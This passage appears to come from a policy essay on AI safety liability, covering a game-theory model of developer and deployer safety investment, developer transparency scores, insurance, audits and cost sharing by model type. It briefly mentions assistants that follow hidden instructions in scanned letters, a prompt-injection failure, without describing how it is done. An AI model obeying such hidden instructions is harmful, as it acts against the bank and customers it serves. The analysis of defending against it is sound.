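specialist: ½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

The specialist moves last. Each extra unit of safety earns it ½ and costs it 2(s₁ − s₀), so it stops after adding 0.25. The developer knows that the specialist will add 0.25 however much the developer invests, and by the same reasoning it also invests 0.25. The product's safety level is therefore 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.40, below its current safety of 0.50, but puts this duty only on the specialist. Safety then falls to 0.40, because the developer does better by investing nothing. The specialist has to reach 0.40 by itself or give up the sale, and it complies because it still makes a small profit. The developer receives half of 0.40, or 0.20, without spending anything, compared with the 0.1875 it earned before.

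The developer prefers this strategy whenever half the required level is more than 0.1875, so any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires. The table applies the formulas to several rules, all with the equal split.

| Minimum level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
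| Specialist: 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist: 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist: 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer: 0.50; specialist: 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule for the specialist raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. Rules for both firms make the product safer and raise both firms' profits. The firms couldn't have reached this result by promise alone. Once the developer had invested 0.50, the specialist would have earned more by adding only 0.25, so its promise would not have been credible without a rule.

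Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms share the revenue in a game of this form, some weak rule backfires. Renegotiating the split doesn't necessarily help. In their example with a minimum of 0.49, the split that maximizes joint profit gives the developer about 88% of the revenue, and safety still ends at 0.49.

The result assumes that the specialist can replace whatever safety work the developer leaves out and that the developer earns money from the product. These assumptions may not hold for real firms. A bank, for example, can't filter the pretraining data of a finished model. A developer that gives the weights away and earns nothing from the product invests nothing in safety even without a rule, so a weak rule for specialists can't make it invest less. The specialist would still reach 0.50 alone, but the total cost would double, from 0.125 to 0.25.

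Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found no backfiring in a model with several competing specialists. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. Tsoy's developer invests in safety before it negotiates its fee, so it can charge more for an AI model that saves its customers work. A safety rule for customers then makes a safe AI model more valuable.

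But even in Tsoy's model, the developer may invest too little, because it captures only part of the benefit. It also invests less when it charges by the token than when it charges a subscription, which is a little worrying given how many firms pay by the token. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce rules perfectly, that specialists are alike and that the harms aren't catastrophic. Together, the two models give regulators a reason to check what developers will stop doing in response to rules for deployers, though they don't show that such rules generally backfire.

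### Regulate the developer, the use or the whole chain?

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for putting duties on the developers of the most capable models. Society relies heavily on these companies to discover the dangers of their own products, and Ramakrishnan considers liability after the fact inadequate for this and in some ways perverse. One plausible reason is that a developer that looks for dangers also produces evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to ensure in advance that developers investigate and reduce the risks. Some risks also have little to do with the deployer's intended use. For example, a bank that uses a model to answer mortgage questions has no reason to test whether the model can attack a power company.

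These duties could be hard on developers of open-weight models. Moonshot earns nothing when a bank runs Kimi on the bank's own machines, so it would have to pay for safety work with no income from that use. In Tsoy's model, a strict enough rule can drive out even a developer that collects fees, and one that collects none has even more reason to stop publishing weights. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* also warns that liability could end the software industry's dynamism.

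Supporters can reply that a free model can do as much harm as a paid one. They can also limit the duty to testing and safeguards before release, and apply it only to the most capable models. This would cost little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train one, and a government could subsidize it. The reply is much weaker if the developer also has to pay for every mistake its model makes at a bank.

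The Cato Institute's argument about securities law supports attaching duties to uses instead. The bank knows whether its assistant explains fees or decides on loans, and it can choose how much checking each use needs. This approach also spares open-weight developers. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) likewise proposes that liability for open-source AI fall first on the deployer who adapts the model.

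But a deployer may lack both the knowledge and the control that its duties require. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the person who approves an AI system's last step can face liability while the designer of the component that caused the error does not. Laufer and colleagues' result also suggests that developers might respond to deployers' duties by doing less safety work themselves. Defenders of this approach can answer that deployers will demand safer models from their suppliers. A large bank can make such demands, but a credit union that buys a model on standard terms can only choose another supplier.

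Others want developers and deployers to share responsibility. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue would make manufacturers and deployers jointly bear the cost of physical injuries, even if neither was careless. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* favors joint liability when a system keeps learning from its users, because the developer and the deployer then have to cooperate to fix it. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Colorado's new law divides fault between developers and deployers by how much each contributed, at least in some discrimination cases.

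Sharing safety work can lead to duplicated effort and long arguments over who caused what. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) found that when several causes combine, the best rule could be anything from no liability to strict liability, depending on the conditions. Lawmakers could avoid part of this problem by giving each firm a specific job. If the developer has to document known tricks and the bank has to check for them, neither can wait for the other to act. An open-weight developer's job would mostly end at release, when it loses control of the copies.

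Shared duties seem the best fit for the ordinary mistakes of a bank's AI assistant, since both the developer and the bank can help reduce them. With catastrophic misuse, the case for placing duties on developers is stronger, because a careful bank can't prevent it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) likewise argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses and harms need different rules.

### What developers tell deployers

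A bank can do its share of the work only if it knows enough about the model. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains, users best understand how they will use an AI system but may not know about failures that somebody found earlier in the chain. For the bank's assistant, the most useful information would be:

- **Test results**, including which version the developer tested. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that developers disclose whether this differs from the version they released, and whether they left any earlier tests unreported.
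- **Known failures**, described precisely enough to act on. "May follow instructions in scanned letters" is more useful than "may make mistakes".
- **Changes between versions**, so that the bank knows when to repeat its own tests.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 13 developers against 100 indicators of what a company discloses about its main model. The table gives the results that matter most to a deployer.

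| What the developer disclosed | Developers, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| A policy for numbering and retiring versions | At most 7 |
| Which outside organizations it hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Results of its own risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests | 1 |

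Developers tell customers much more about what a model can do than about how it can fail. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help to sell a model, while disclosing its risks may invite lawsuits. If so, stricter liability could lead developers to disclose even less about risks unless the law also requires disclosure.

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. These scores may exaggerate the decline, since the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made many others stricter. They also studied models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so some companies may have improved since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes publishing test results before deployment as common practice, though a published result can be too vague to meet the index's standard.

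Developers that publish their models' weights aren't always open about the risks. IBM, which publishes its weights, scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30. DeepSeek got no points for the protections and guidance it offers to firms that build on its models. Developers can lack information too, as IBM and Writer said they know too little about how their customers use their models.

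Documentation is worse for the many models that other people have modified. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites a study of 61,665 model pages that found only 16.8% had a section on ethics. Research summarized in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that documentation on Hugging Face is often incomplete and that people track versions poorly. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* adds that safety sections often contain general warnings but no details of how the model was tested or what went wrong. A bank that downloads such a model can't tell whether the model's refusals come from the original developer or from someone's later changes.

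### Insurance and audits

Insurance could help with firms that can't pay. If the law required the startup in the earlier example to insure the full $1 million, the insurer would expect to pay out $100,000 and would have to charge at least that much. A $20,000 test that removed the risk would then save the startup up to $100,000 in premiums, so the startup would have a good reason to run it.

Insurance works here only if the insurer can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and the insurer would have the same trouble getting information as the bank. It also requires that losses not all happen at once. If 1,000 insured banks use the same model, one newly discovered way to trick the model could produce 1,000 claims in a week.

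Ordinary insurance policies may not cover much of this anyway. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a general liability policy might pay if a developer's AI agent is part of a physical product that injures someone or damages property. Some cyber policies might cover a carelessly built agent, but that is unusual. Neither kind of policy clearly covers an assistant that gives bad mortgage advice.

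Trout looks to nuclear power as a model for handling catastrophic accidents. Many countries make a nuclear plant's operator alone liable, up to a limit, and require insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* refers to a similar proposal for AI, which would make developers liable up to a cap, without proof of carelessness, and exempt everyone else. Exempting deployers makes it clear who needs insurance, but it also removes deployers' financial reason to be careful, which matters mainly if they can help prevent the catastrophe.

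Audits can supply some of the information that developers don't publish. An outside auditor could read confidential test results and confirm that they apply to the version being sold, without revealing the details to attackers. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the developer, checked by an audit, never reduces total investment in safety as long as the developer stays in the market. But the model assumes that the audit always works, and real auditors may depend on the companies they examine for future business. An AI model that a vendor has fine-tuned would also need its own audit.

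### How the answer changes with the mix of models

Which party is the least-cost avoider depends on which models firms use. If 1,000 banks each spend $5,000 separately on a filter for the flaw that makes assistants follow hidden instructions, the total is $5 million. The table shows cheaper arrangements under illustrative assumptions.

| What most banks use | Cheaper arrangement | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
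| A closed general model | The developer retrains it once for $1 million | $1 million |
| An unmodified open-weight general model | Ten hosts spend $50,000 each to protect 900 banks, and the other 100 banks buy filters | $1 million |
| Fine-tuned models | 25 modifiers each spend $60,000 to test and repair a model that 40 banks share | $1.5 million |

**If most firms use closed general models**, the developer should do most of the safety work on the model itself, since one repair reaches every paying customer. Deployers such as banks would still control what the assistant may do, but they need notice before the developer changes the model, because a fix for one customer's problem can break another customer's prompt. Rules for deployers alone are also most likely to backfire in this case, since the developer shares in the revenue and could leave more of the work to its customers.

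**If most firms use unmodified open-weight models**, the developer should test them thoroughly and publish the results before release, because it can do little afterwards. If only 300 of the 1,000 banks installed a corrected version, the other 700 would still need filters, and the total cost would be $4.5 million. Cloud hosts should take over the continuing work of offering filters and watching for abuse, since they earn money from the traffic and the developer may have no income from the model.

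If most firms use fine-tuned models, the companies that modify them should do more of the safety work, because the original developer's fixes and test results may no longer apply. Modifiers should pass on their own test results along with whatever the developer disclosed about the original model. Insurance and audits would be most useful here, because many modifiers may be small companies with little money to pay for a serious mistake. The developer would still have to publish tests that others can repeat.
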